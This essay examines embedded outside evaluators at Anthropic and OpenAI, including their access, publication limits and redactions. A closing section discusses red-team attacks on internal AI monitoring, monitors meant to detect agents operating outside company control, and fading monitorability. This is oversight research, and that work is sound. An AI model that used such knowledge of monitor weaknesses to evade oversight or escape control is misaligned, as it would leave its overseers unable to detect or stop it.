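Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would get employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have company equipment and desks, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

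OpenAI announced its own arrangement a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each has agreed with the company on the scope of its assessment.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's report | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto the review | Anthropic could remove anything, and removed nothing |
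| METR's six staff at Anthropic | Similar to that of the company's own risk assessors | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Only in predefined categories, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within the scope agreed with each | They publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

An outside evaluator's right to publish its conclusions is less useful if the evidence has to stay secret. Between August and October, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in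 October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

Anthropic explained that the redactions removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is a reasonable motive, but most readers still have to trust METR's judgement. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what was withheld.

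Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it was published without redactions, while redactions removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment. The November evaluators' better access probably explains much of the difference. Evaluators who see a company's training data and computing budgets have more secrets to reveal than those who see only its written argument. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered an earlier pilot with four companies, METR stated that redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

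Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. But bank examiners represent a public authority that can demand records by law, and banks cannot remove them, while METR works at Anthropic by agreement. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. This would remove one source of pressure, but an evaluator that needs the company's permission to return may still hesitate to offend it. The company planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

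Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing. Companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could clearly verify or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Evaluators of AI risk have to use their judgement because they lack the accepted rules that financial auditors can apply. If the evidence behind their judgements stays secret, other researchers cannot dispute them and better methods will be slow to develop. This is a stronger objection to redactions than the complaint that the public has to trust METR.

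### Whether anyone tests the overseers

Much of this work concerns what a model might do, but evaluators have also begun to test the systems used to monitor models. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring, with similar results. Both tests appear in METR's *Updates*.

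*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) explains that developers now rely mainly on AI monitors to watch the agents that work inside their companies. It proposes that outside evaluators examine six specific claims about these monitors, including that they cover every internal use of agents, would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and are themselves trustworthy. Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn leads, has announced a pilot with OpenAI. Such specific claims partly answer Cotra, because an evaluator could refute the claim of complete coverage by finding an internal agent that no monitor covers.

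One common way to monitor an AI agent is to have a second AI model read its written reasoning as well as its actions. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, so a monitor that passes a check this year could miss more next year even if nobody changes it.

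Even a good monitor usually just alerts a person, who has to read the message, judge it and stop the agent. monika_j and Hobbhahn come closest to covering this step. They ask whether somebody would notice a subverted monitor and properly disclose the incident, but not how to contain the damage. In the summaries of its two monitoring tests, METR mentions vulnerabilities in the systems but gives no catch rate or response time for the employees who receive the alerts. Judging by the work they have described, the evaluators test the model and its automated monitors much more thoroughly than the people who respond to alerts.

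Evaluators based inside the company are well placed to change this. They could insert a realistic record of a misbehaving agent into the monitoring system one evening, without warning the staff on duty, and measure how long the staff take to halt the agent. The result would hardly help competitors build better models, so the company would have little reason to redact it.
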